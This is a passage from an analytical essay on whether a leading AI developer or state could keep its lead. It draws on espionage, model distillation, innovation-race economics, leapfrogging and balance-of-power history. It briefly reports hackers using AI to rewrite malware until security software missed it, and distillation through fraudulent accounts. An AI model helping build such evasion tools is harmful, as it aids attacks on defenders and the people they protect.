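Rivals can learn some secrets directly from publications and others from a product, even if its maker explains little. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers made reasoning models within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can encourage rivals simply by showing that it is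 possible.

AI could speed up this kind of reconstruction, because it consists largely of experiments and programming. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving its own. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from other companies' products.

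A leader may be more vulnerable to espionage than Kokotajlo implies by assuming that spying would hardly speed up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intruders who use AI to attack more targets faster and with fewer resources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that hackers whose methods resembled those of a Russian group used AI to build a system that detected when security software had caught their malware and rewrote it until it got through.

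These hackers targeted Ukrainian officials and soldiers, not AI research, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were unusual. Defenders can also use AI. But if AI can do much of an intruder's work, the number of skilled human spies limits espionage less than it did in the 1940s. A single successful theft can also reveal years of secrets, however fast the leader discovered them.

### Learning from a rival's answers

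Companies used to be able to sell a product while keeping their method secret. Selling access to an AI model still hides its code and training data, but a rival can buy access and train its own model on the answers. AI developers call this *distillation*. It is a common and legitimate way to make small, cheap versions of one's own models, but many companies forbid customers to use it to build competing ones.

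Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

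The reported numbers have since become much larger. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, warns that such counts are model providers' allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

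A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents provides some evidence from outside American AI companies. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Chinese companies have developed software that automatically collects training data from American models, and that the practice has spread from universities to industry. Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. This automation distinguishes distillation from hiring a rival's researchers. The speed of distillation depends mainly on how soon the leader offers a new model and how much data the follower can collect from it.

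One recent case suggests how quickly a rival could use a leader's model to train its own. The US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, on 9 June 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). If the agencies are right and Moonshot had no access to Fable 5 before 9 June, answers from Fable 5 went into a rival model within about five weeks.

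The agencies' advisory isn't reliable in every detail. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after the original R1. Even if the claim about Kimi K3 is true, Moonshot probably did most of the training before Fable 5 was available, since K3 is a very large model. Distillation can add some of a leader's latest skills to a nearly finished model, but the follower still has to build the rest of the model.

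### How much distillation carries over

The agencies describe distillation as the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an AI researcher argues instead that distillation helps models start learning to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, takes a similar view in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models process, which could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably too few to make much difference. He also notes that training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the weaker model worse, and that understanding why takes research.

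In his view, the most important limit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and getting feedback on its attempts. Copying a stronger model's answers through distillation makes catching up less expensive, but those answers can't replace the follower's own model's attempts, and generating those attempts takes most of the computing power.

Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the best models' general abilities with several times less computing power. For some narrow skills, such as solving a particular kind of mathematics problem, it can save far more. But smaller models retain less of the original model's ability. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a competition mathematics test. After training on R1's answers, a model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 72.6%, and one with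 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

Epoch AI doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's computing power. Getting data from a leader's model is evidently much faster than matching the model. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, whereas Moonshot may have needed five weeks to use Fable 5's answers.

Distillation can also help the leader's side. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model. Some of what looks like the follower catching up is a gain for both sides, like the wind that pushes both cars in Kokotajlo's comparison.

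### Whether secrets matter as much as hardware

Kokotajlo measured progress in ideas, but a leader may owe its position mainly to its hardware. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effects of ideas and hardware. They compared the scores of 809 language models on a test of general knowledge and reasoning with the computing power used to train them, their release dates and their developers. Among the best models, computing power accounted for 80 to 90% of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the top model at the start, while shared improvements in methods made training only 7.5 times as efficient.

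If that pattern holds, a follower that learned all of the leader's secrets would stay behind until it had similar hardware. The result probably understates the value of ideas, because developers need new methods to use so much hardware. The data end in March 2025, so they include little of the later work on reasoning.

Advantages specific to one developer mattered more for smaller models, where they contributed about as much as shared progress to the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the in-house share, and it suggests very roughly 50%, although these advantages include good data and engineering as well as secret ideas. At 50%, the leader in the earlier table would need a hundredfold speed-up to dominate, the upper end of Christiano's range.

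The share of discoveries that a leader makes in-house could rise. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research than their competitors can, and expects this to become much more important within a few years. A leader could also keep its best model for its own research and sell only weaker ones. Rivals couldn't distil a model they had no access to, and few people would know enough about the leader's discoveries to take them elsewhere. The leader would lose revenue, and rivals could still steal the model or make the same discoveries with their own AI. But this would be much closer to the situation Kokotajlo first imagined, in which a project makes most of the discoveries it uses and keeps them to itself.

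## When followers overtake a leader by inventing something new

A follower that only copies the leader can catch up, but it needs something the leader lacks to overtake it. Economists call it *leapfrogging* when a follower moves ahead with a new method without first catching up on the old one. Since the 1960s they have argued about whether the leader or one of its rivals is more likely to make the next important invention. Most of their work is about companies that compete for profit, so some of it applies poorly to governments.

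### Who gains more from the next invention

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave an early reason to expect innovation from a leader's rivals. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) recounts that he showed in 1962 that a monopolist may invest too little in innovation because a new product takes profits away from its old one, which is called the *replacement effect*. If a leader earns 100 a year from its current technology and would earn 150 from a better one, switching adds only 50 a year. An outsider that earns nothing now would gain the full 150.

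Arrow's monopolist faced no rival that might invent the better technology first. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a leader that does face one and reached the opposite conclusion. Such a leader also has to count what it would lose if the rival succeeded, so it may be willing to pay more than the rival to stay ahead.

The invented profits below show when each argument applies.

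| Who invents the new technology | If it makes the old one worthless | If the old one still sells |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Leader 100, rival 0 | Leader 100, rival 0 |
| The leader | Leader 150, rival 0 | Leader 150, rival 0 |
| The rival | Leader 0, rival 150 | Leader 40, rival 80 |

In the bottom right cell, the two companies together earn only 120 because competition lowers their prices. If the rival is certain to invent the technology unless the leader does so first, the leader gains 110 by inventing it (150 instead of 40), and the rival would gain only 80. So the leader will outspend the rival. If the new technology makes the old one worthless, each company would gain 150 by inventing it.

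Reinganum (1984) replied in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* that research is uncertain. A leader can't know that a rival would have succeeded, so it may be spending money only to replace its own profits. She found that the leader then invests less than a challenger and makes the invention less than half the time.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rival would succeed if the leader didn't. If the new technology makes the old one worthless, the leader gains 130 on average and the rival gains 150. If the old technology still sells, the leader gains 98 and the rival only 80. The same leader therefore has the weaker incentive when the invention is revolutionary and the stronger one when it is modest. (With these numbers, the rival has more to gain in both cases if its chance of success is below 50%.)

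In *Innovation by Leaders*, however, Etro finds that the replacement effect disappears if the leader commits to a research budget in advance and anyone can join the race. Outsiders keep joining until another project would be unprofitable, so the projects the leader adds displace some of theirs. The leader's research therefore doesn't make the invention arrive any sooner or cut short the profits from its old technology. But few outsiders can join a race in which each competitor needs data centres worth tens of billions of dollars.

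Governments can face similar choices about weapons. Britain had the world's largest fleet of battleships in 1906, when it launched HMS *Dreadnought* and made them all look obsolete. Britain built the ship partly because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ones. The new design gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly equal start, but Britain built more of the new ships and stayed ahead.

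### When a small lead ends the race

A follower may not find it worthwhile to compete at all. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues studied this in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). In their model, one company could expect to profit from the research, but two would both lose money on average if neither gave up. A company's chance of discovery rises with its experience, and it can't choose to gain experience faster.

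In this model, a company that starts a day early stays a day ahead in experience. It will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor, and from then on it won't quit. The follower can foresee this, so it never starts, even though it would have had almost as good a chance as the leader of making the discovery first.

Followers compete if luck can put them ahead. Suppose two companies have to make a basic discovery before they can turn it into a product. The less experienced company might make the discovery first, and its rival might then give up.

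A follower may also be able to catch up before the leader sees it happening. In another version of the model, a company can take one step towards the invention in each period, or two steps at more than twice the cost. It learns what its rival did only after the period ends. A follower that is two or more steps behind always gives up, but one that is a single step behind sometimes takes two steps in the hope that the leader will take only one.

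For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, and taking one step costs 5 while taking two at once costs 12. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If both finish together, the one that has gone further wins, and chance decides an exact tie. If the leader always took one step, the follower would catch up. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit and the leader would be wasting money on the extra step. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader takes two steps 76% of the time, the follower gives up 86% of the time, and the follower draws level in only about 3% of races.

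A larger prize makes evenly matched companies compete harder, but it doesn't bring a follower that is two steps behind back into the race. If the companies can see each other's progress sooner, an even smaller lead is enough to end the race.

Hidden progress can help a leader too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that could all agree to slow down but see a rival's progress only when that rival releases a new system. The longer progress stays hidden, the larger the lead a company can build by breaking the agreement before its rival responds.

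The prediction that followers give up depends on what they gain by staying in the race. A government that expects its rival to subjugate it has a reason to continue even if it will probably lose, and second place in a technology race is often worth something. Even companies that care only about the prize may not give up. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, finds that under some conditions the trailing company works to catch up, partly because a leader can ease off when its existing knowledge gives it a good chance of success.

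### A race for the next breakthrough

A leader that invents more than any single rival can still invent less than its rivals combined. Suppose a leader makes a breakthrough every 10 years on average, and each of its five rivals makes one every 20 years. Together, the rivals make 2.5 breakthroughs for each one the leader makes, so the probability that the next breakthrough comes from a rival is 2.5/3.5, or 5/7.

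If every breakthrough puts its inventor in the lead, a leader stays ahead until a rival makes one, which takes four years on average. If everyone makes breakthroughs ten times as often, the probability is still 5/7, but the average time in the lead falls to about five months.

The leader can't stay ahead longer by inventing more. If the leader alone became ten times as inventive, it would make 80% of the breakthroughs, but a rival's first breakthrough would arrive just as soon. *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum, 1985) finds a similar pattern in a model in which companies choose how much to invest. Each leader has a monopoly until a more inventive challenger displaces it.

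The result is very different if a breakthrough is smaller than the lead. Suppose that the leader is three steps ahead of every rival, and that each breakthrough moves its inventor one step forward from its own position. If the leader is more inventive than a given rival:

*chance that the rival ever passes = (rival's rate ÷ leader's rate)^(lead in steps + 1)*

Each rival is half as inventive as the leader and has to gain four steps to pass, so its chance of ever passing is (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. The chance that any of the five ever passes is at most 5 in 16. In this version, the leader does benefit from becoming more inventive. If being ahead brings in enough money and talent to double the leader's rate of invention, each rival's chance falls to 1 in 256.

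| | Average reign if one breakthrough takes the lead | Each rival's chance of ever passing if the leader is three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 4 years | 1 in 16 |
| Everyone ten times as inventive | 5 months | 1 in 16 |
| Only the leader twice as inventive | 4 years | 1 in 256 |

A leader that relaxes can lose this protection. If the replacement effect made it only as inventive as each rival, every rival would eventually pass it, although that could take a very long time. Leaks would also weaken the protection. If rivals can learn everything the leader knows before they make their own breakthrough, they start from the leader's position and need only one step to pass it. A leader that wants a lead of several steps therefore needs a store of secret ideas like the one in Kokotajlo's model.

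The size of breakthroughs affects both how long a lead lasts and who has the stronger incentive to innovate. Rivals have more incentive than the leader to pursue a revolutionary invention, and one of them needs to succeed only once to take the lead. When inventions are modest, the leader may have the stronger incentive, and its rivals have to succeed several times to overtake it.

### What happened in the disk drive industry

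Economists have often tested these ideas on manufacturers of hard disk drives, which competed to fit more data onto a given area of disk. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that companies that trailed the leader innovated more, as Reinganum's theory predicts. This held when he controlled for technological opportunity, financing constraints and turnover among firms. The pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use and when many new companies were entering.

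*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites two other studies, from 1995 and 2004, that also find catch-up behaviour by firms that are behind. This is good evidence that followers don't give up, but weaker evidence that they overtake the leader, because they can make a lot of progress just by doing what the leader has already done.

The economist Mitsuru Igami studied why established companies were slower than newcomers to move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes the three factors he compared. Established companies would lose sales of their old drives, which should slow them down. Their incentive to act before newcomers did should speed them up, as should any ability to make the new drives more cheaply.

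Igami used data on manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to estimate a model in which they decide whether to leave the market, stay as they are or adopt the new drive. In a draft of the study, he found that established companies had strong reasons to act first and a substantial cost advantage. They were still reluctant to adopt the new drive, and the threat to sales of their old drives explained at least 51% of their lag behind newcomers. This strongly supports the replacement effect, although the percentage depends on the model's assumptions and comes from one technological change in one industry.

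The tests in *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which cover the drive industry from 1977 to 1997, support a model in which small companies bring their inventions to market themselves when they pioneer a new generation of drives. In mature generations, the leaders tend to stay in place, and small companies license their inventions. A follower's invention can therefore strengthen the leader if the leader licenses it.

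A leader that understands the danger from a new technology and spends heavily to meet it may still be overtaken, because its staff and habits suit the old technology. Among manufacturers of the machines that print circuits onto chips, established companies invested more than newcomers in small improvements, but their research was much less productive than the newcomers' when they tried to exploit radical innovations.

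### Why a leading country may pass up a new technology

Countries can fall behind even when none of their companies has a monopoly to protect. *Leapfrogging in International Competition* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1993) explains this with a model of two countries, called Britain and the United States. In the model, a country gets better at making a product with practice, and most of what it learns stays inside its borders because people pass on skills in person. As long as technology improves gradually, the leader's advantage grows.

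Suppose British workers earn twice as much as American ones because Britain is so good at the old technology. Then someone invents a new technology that will eventually be much better, but nobody has experience with it yet.

| | Daily wage | Items per worker per day | Labour cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, old technology | $20 | 100 | 20 cents |
| Britain, new technology | $20 | 60 | 33 cents |
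| United States, new technology | $10 | 60 | 17 cents |

A British company that switched to the new technology would lose money, but an American company using it can undercut the British. The Americans then improve with practice. If the new technology eventually lets a worker make 200 items a day and the old one never allows more than 110, the United States takes the lead.

British companies might foresee this and still not switch. In the model, what one company learns benefits all the others in the country, so each would rather let another bear the early losses. Arrow's monopolist delays because that is good for its profits, whereas these companies each decide sensibly for themselves but the result is bad for Britain as a whole. A well-informed government could pay them to switch.

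The leader loses its place this way only if wages in the two countries are far apart and the new technology looks worse to experienced producers at first. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use with the new one, and the new one must have much more room to improve.

Brezis and colleagues have in mind the Dutch, whom the British overtook in the eighteenth century, and then the British themselves. They cite these estimates of income per person, in 1970 US dollars:

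| | 1700 | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 440 | 400 | 831 | 1,773 | 4,396 |
| United Kingdom | 288 | 454 | 972 | 2,094 | 3,981 |
| United States | – | 372 | 764 | 3,211 | 6,055 |
| Japan | – | 251 | 251 | 585 | 4,419 |

Britain's income was 27% ahead of the United States' in 1870 and 35% behind it in 1950. Britain lost its lead even though its own income more than doubled over that period.

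The theory fits the Dutch case better than the British one. Dutch wages were higher than English wages, and Dutch investors with profitable shipping and banking businesses had little reason to take up cotton spinning. But American workers generally earned more than British workers in the nineteenth century, so cheap labour can't explain why the United States overtook Britain. Expensive labour was one reason American manufacturers wanted machines. Germany fits the theory better, since wages there were lower than in Britain.

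Britain also lost ground in technologies it had invented. The English chemist William Perkin made the first commercially successful synthetic dye in 1856, but by 1914 German companies made most of the world's dyes. In the 1870s, two English cousins, Sidney Gilchrist Thomas and Percy Gilchrist, found a way to make good steel from iron ore containing phosphorus. The method was much more useful to Germany than to Britain because Germany had large deposits of that ore.

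### Adopting a technology more widely than its inventor

Cases like these support the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's view that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. A *Book Review* of his *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* describes how he applies this view to three periods. He focuses on *general-purpose technologies*, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which raise productivity in many industries at once.

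Ding attributes Britain's rise during the first Industrial Revolution more to its use of iron machinery throughout the economy than to its lead in cotton or its invention of the steam engine. Henry Cort's puddling process made good iron affordable, and practical education produced workers who could operate and improve the machines. The United States pulled ahead in the late nineteenth century without needing the best scientific research. It trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and standardised parts so that many industries could use specialised machines.

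Ding's third case is Japan's failed challenge to the United States. Brezis and colleagues wrote in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States, and many people at the time agreed. Japan had captured large shares of the world market in consumer electronics and semiconductors. But the United States used computers more widely across its economy, and Japan never took the lead.

Ding's three cases leave room for other explanations. Japan also had a financial crash in the early 1990s and an ageing population, and the United States had a far larger domestic market than Britain. Still, Ding's theory helps explain why a follower can overtake a leader without inventing anything first, and why a leader can keep its lead despite a rival's breakthroughs if it puts them to better use. Both processes took decades in his examples, so they would matter less in a race that ended before most industries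 had adopted the technology.

### When faster invention unseats a leader and when it entrenches one

If AI speeds up everyone's research, the leader's prospects depend on what kind of discoveries result. New designs that make existing systems obsolete would put the leader at risk from every capable rival, and the more rivals there were, the sooner one would overtake it. A stream of small improvements, each of which works only for a developer that already has the previous ones, would favour the leader, particularly if its better AI also made it more inventive than its rivals.

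A leader can also survive large breakthroughs by its rivals if it can copy them quickly. In the race where everyone is ten times as inventive, the five rivals together make a breakthrough about every five months. If the leader needs a month to copy each one and regain the lead, it is still ahead about four fifths of the time. A leader with much more hardware than its rivals might manage this, because it could use their discoveries on a larger scale. A rival is more likely to stay ahead if it can keep its discovery secret, or if using it requires skills and equipment that the leader lacks.

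One competitor can gain permanent control even when the lead changes often. Suppose that every breakthrough takes the lead, nobody can copy, and staying ahead for six months is enough to gain permanent control. At the original rates, the first leader has an 88% chance of staying ahead that long. If everyone is ten times as inventive, its chance falls to 29%, but each later leader also has a chance of at least 22%. The chance that at least one of the first five leaders stays ahead for six months is about 74%, and five leads last less than two years in total on average.

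But if gaining control took two years even at the faster rate of invention, the first leader would have less than a 1% chance of staying ahead that long.

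## When weaker actors combine against a leader

A leader that no single rival could overtake may still lose its place if its rivals join forces. By Kokotajlo's chess ratings, the Axis powers of 1941 outclassed many countries individually but were weaker than the rest of the world combined. Political scientists call it *balancing* when states act to check a stronger one. A state balances internally by building more weapons or copying the leader's methods, and externally by forming an alliance.

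Nearly all the research on balancing is about states, which have no higher authority to protect them. A company that fears a dominant competitor can complain to a court or a regulator.

### Why states oppose the strongest

The best-known theory comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no world government to protect them, so they have to worry about any state that becomes strong enough to conquer them, even if it seems friendly now. Waltz therefore expected them to arm themselves or form alliances against it. He later said that "in international politics, success leads to failure" (quoted in Schweller 1994, *Bandwagoning for Profit*).

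Stephen Walt thinks states respond to threats more than to power. He judges how threatening a state is by its total strength, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This explains why western European countries allied with the United States after 1945. The United States was much richer than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army was in Germany. In *The origins of alliances*, Walt examined Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined together against a threatening power more often than they sided with it.

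If Waltz is right, a leader's growing power is enough to unite others against it. But Walt's theory implies that a distant leader that seems harmless could get very far ahead before anyone resists, and that some countries might even help it because they fear a neighbour more. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) therefore counts an action as balancing only if it is meant to check a state that could dominate the whole system. An alliance with that state against a local enemy doesn't count, even if the enemy is a real threat.

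### Joining the leader or leaving the work to others

A weaker state can also join the stronger side, which is called *bandwagoning*. This is most tempting for a state that is too weak to affect the outcome, is near the leader, and has no allies who could arrive in time. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, considers bandwagoning riskier for most other states, because the leader may stop being benevolent once it has won. A new member also tends to have more influence in a weaker alliance, which needs it more.

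Schweller objects that states often join the stronger side out of greed. Italy declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had nearly beaten the French, because Mussolini wanted a share of the spoils. A state content with what it has may look for safety, but a dissatisfied one may see the leader's rise as an opportunity.

*Buck-passing* means leaving others to resist the leader. John Mearsheimer, who expects great powers to seek dominance whenever they can, thinks geography largely determines which states do this. The leader's neighbours are its most likely victims and can defend their own borders fairly easily. A more distant state has less to fear and would have to send its forces a long way, so it is tempted to let the neighbours fight. This can work well if the neighbours hold out, but if they lose, the distant state has fewer allies against a stronger leader.

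The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to act even when all their members would benefit. Suppose six states fear the same leader. If one of them spends 3 on weapons, each of the six becomes safer by an amount it values at 1. The group gains 6 for a cost of 3, but the state that pays gains only 1, so none pays. If one state has so much to lose that it values the weapons at 4, it will buy them alone, and the other five will benefit for free. In 1966 Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO, where larger members tended to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

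A coalition may also fail because its members don't trust each other to resist. Suppose five states can stop a leader only if all of them resist. Each values successful resistance at 10, submission at 4, and failed resistance at 0. Resisting is then worthwhile only if the chance that the other four all resist is above 40%. If each of the four is 80% likely to resist, independently of the others, that chance is 41%. At 75% each, it falls to 32%, and submitting is the better choice. All five could therefore prefer successful resistance to submission and still submit because they have slightly too little confidence in one another.

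### How much strength a coalition has to pool

Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's resources and everyone else together has 60%. The others have more in total, but their languages, equipment, plans and priorities differ. To match the leader, they have to turn at least two thirds of their resources into joint strength, since two thirds of 60 is 40.

They also have limited time if the leader is growing faster. If it grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year and the others grow at 10%, the time before it passes them is:

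*years left = ln(share of resources pooled × 60 ÷ 40) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. The last column of the table shows what happens if the others manage to grow at 20%.

| Share of its resources the coalition can pool | Time left if it grows at 10% | Time left if it grows at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 11 months | 22 months |
| 70% | 3 months | 6 months |
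| Two thirds | None | None |

A coalition that starts with one and a half times the leader's resources has about two years before the leader outgrows it, if it wastes nothing. If it wastes a fifth of its resources, it has less than half as long. The coalition must pool 67% of its resources to match the leader at the start, but because the leader keeps growing, it must pool 81% after one year and more than 99% after two. A coalition that can pool only half its resources at first, and needs a year of negotiations and joint exercises to reach 80%, never matches the leader.

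A member that joins the leader weakens a coalition more than one that becomes neutral. If the leader has 40% of the world's resources and the coalition has the other 60%, the loss of a member with 12% to neutrality leaves the coalition with 48%, and it must pool five sixths of that to match the leader. If that member joins the leader instead, the leader has 52% and the coalition can't match it even by pooling everything.

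Growth rates matter most, and a coalition might be able to change them. Its members could share technology and trade freely among themselves, which is why Davidson expects a bloc with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. They could also deny the leader something it needs. But each of these measures requires most members to take part, so they are hard to organise for the same reasons as a joint army.

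Matching the leader's resources is also an imperfect measure of a coalition's success. Defenders may be able to hold out with fewer resources than an attacker, especially if they have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. A coalition trying to force a leader to shut down its laboratories would probably need far more resources than the leader has.

### What happened in earlier state systems

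Waltz claimed that his theory applied to all periods, but the evidence for it came mostly from modern Europe, where Spain, France and Germany had each failed to dominate the continent. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looks for the same pattern elsewhere, using eight cases, two of them about Rome, that together cover more than two thousand years.

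| State system | Period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria dominated most of the region until a coalition destroyed it |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | An alliance of Greek cities defeated a Persian invasion |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BC | Rome came to rule all its shores |
| India | About 600–232 BC | One kingdom, Magadha, grew into an empire across most of the subcontinent |
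| China | Up to 221 BC | The state of Qin conquered its six main rivals |
| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztecs and Incas built empires, and Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China was usually dominant, and neighbours such as Korea accepted its higher rank |

One state usually came to dominate. Kaufman and colleagues wrote that "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They then asked whether balance-of-power theory might still be right about what states try to do, since weaker states could have formed coalitions and lost.

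Weaker states often tried to combine against a leader, but members left the work to each other, pursued local quarrels, or weren't sure which state was the real danger. When several states are trying to dominate, an alliance against one may help another. In about 200 BC, for example, Rhodes and Pergamon asked Rome for help against the king of Macedon, who was closer and seemed more threatening. Rome defeated Macedon and eventually ruled all three.

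Even the successful Greek alliance against Persia was small. A bronze column that the victors set up at Delphi lists only 31 cities. Many others stayed neutral or submitted, and Thebes fought on the Persian side.

In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, Nexon (2009) reviewed the book by Kaufman and colleagues with three others and concluded that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory. He thinks a weaker version might hold if it claims only that states tend to balance, without predicting that they will succeed. This is a large concession, because a state that fears a leader's victory cares mainly about whether balancing works.

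However, these cases don't show that a winner-take-all outcome is normal. Kaufman and colleagues call a system hierarchical if one state dominates most of it, even if strong rivals remain outside, as the Parthian Empire did beyond Rome's eastern border. None of the dominant states stayed dominant forever. The Assyrians had conquered Babylon, but in 612 BC the Babylonians joined the Medes, a people from what is now Iran, and destroyed the Assyrian capital. A coalition that fails to stop a leader's rise may therefore still bring it down later, unless the leader has found a way to prevent rebellion permanently.

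Conquest was also more profitable in farming societies, whose wealth came mostly from land. A conqueror who took a province got its harvests every year. Modern wealth depends more on skilled people and complicated equipment, which a war might drive away or destroy. That should make conquest less attractive now, though the lost wealth matters less to a leader that only wants to disarm its rivals.

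Europe may have stayed divided partly because new powers kept joining its wars. Russia and later the United States were on the edge of the European system or outside it, and each helped defeat a state that had come close to dominating the centre. Today's state system covers the whole world, so no outside state is left to rescue a losing coalition.

### Land powers, sea powers and leaders that are far ahead

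Even European states didn't oppose every leader. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined alliances over the last five centuries. They found that states often formed coalitions against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the wider world. Coalitions against the sea power became fewer and smaller when naval power became more concentrated. States formed more and larger alliances with the leading sea power than against it.

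Levy and Thompson explain why sea powers provoke less resistance than land powers. A strong army next door can take a country's territory, while sea powers such as Britain were more interested in access to markets than in conquering other great powers. A technological leader that grows rich by selling its products abroad may similarly provoke less resistance than one with a large army on a rival's border, even if its lead is just as dangerous in the long run.

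The finding doesn't show that states would accept domination by a sea power. Many of Britain's allies joined it because they needed money and ships to fight a land power such as France. If Britain had tried to conquer them, they might have formed an alliance against it too.

Levy and Thompson (2007), in *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, add that European states regularly opposed leading land powers only when those powers were close to dominating the continent. States therefore tend to leave themselves little time. In the simplified model above, a coalition facing a leader with 25% of the world's resources needs to pool only a third of its members' resources. If they wait until the leader has 45%, they need to pool 82%, and at 50% they need to pool everything.

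William Wohlforth argued that a leader can get too far ahead for others to form a coalition against it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many scholars expected other powers to unite against the United States. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) replied that American dominance was durable and peaceful. The United States led in almost every kind of power, and alliances use their members' resources much less efficiently than a single state uses its own. Oceans separated the United States from the other major powers, which had more reason to fear their neighbours. Earlier coalitions had mostly opposed states in the middle of a continent, such as France and Germany. Wohlforth thought the main threat to American dominance was that the United States might withdraw from international affairs.

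No military alliance like the ones that defeated Napoleon or Hitler has formed against the United States since then. Some scholars instead identified *soft balancing*, in which states use diplomacy and other non-military means to restrain a leader, as France and Germany did when they opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Others replied that this was ordinary disagreement. The opposition didn't stop the invasion, so even if it was balancing, it was too weak to constrain the United States on a matter it cared about.

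Layne, a political scientist, had predicted that new great powers would soon emerge to counterbalance the United States. He later admitted that this prediction was wrong, but he defended his reasoning and pointed to China's rise. China has since become a much more serious rival, mainly by building its own economy and armed forces. Wohlforth was right that a grand coalition was unlikely, but the United States' lead has shrunk without one. China's growth also depended heavily on trade with the United States and its allies, so a leader that restricted trade and technology from the beginning might have kept more of its lead.

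Wohlforth's argument is about a leader that wasn't trying to conquer the other great powers. A state that expects the leader to disarm it permanently has much less to lose by resisting. But if the leader is already too strong to resist successfully, greater fear doesn't help the weaker states much. They would have needed to unite earlier, when the danger was less obvious.

### How Qin survived eight coalitions

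Ancient China provides an unusually detailed example of a leader that faced repeated coalitions and still won. Seven major states fought for territory in the fourth and third centuries BC. *Balancing in Ancient China* counts eleven coalitions against three of them between 353 and 241 BC.

| State the coalition opposed | Coalitions | Successful | What happened to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | 2 | 2 | Lost its leading position |
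| Qi | 1 | 1 | Nearly destroyed in 284 BC |
| Qin | 8 | 4 | Conquered the other six by 221 BC |

(The author Qi Haixia and the state of Qi are unrelated.)

Qin lost to four of the eight coalitions against it, but its rivals had to keep stopping it for as long as it survived. If each coalition had an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all eight would succeed was 1 in 256.

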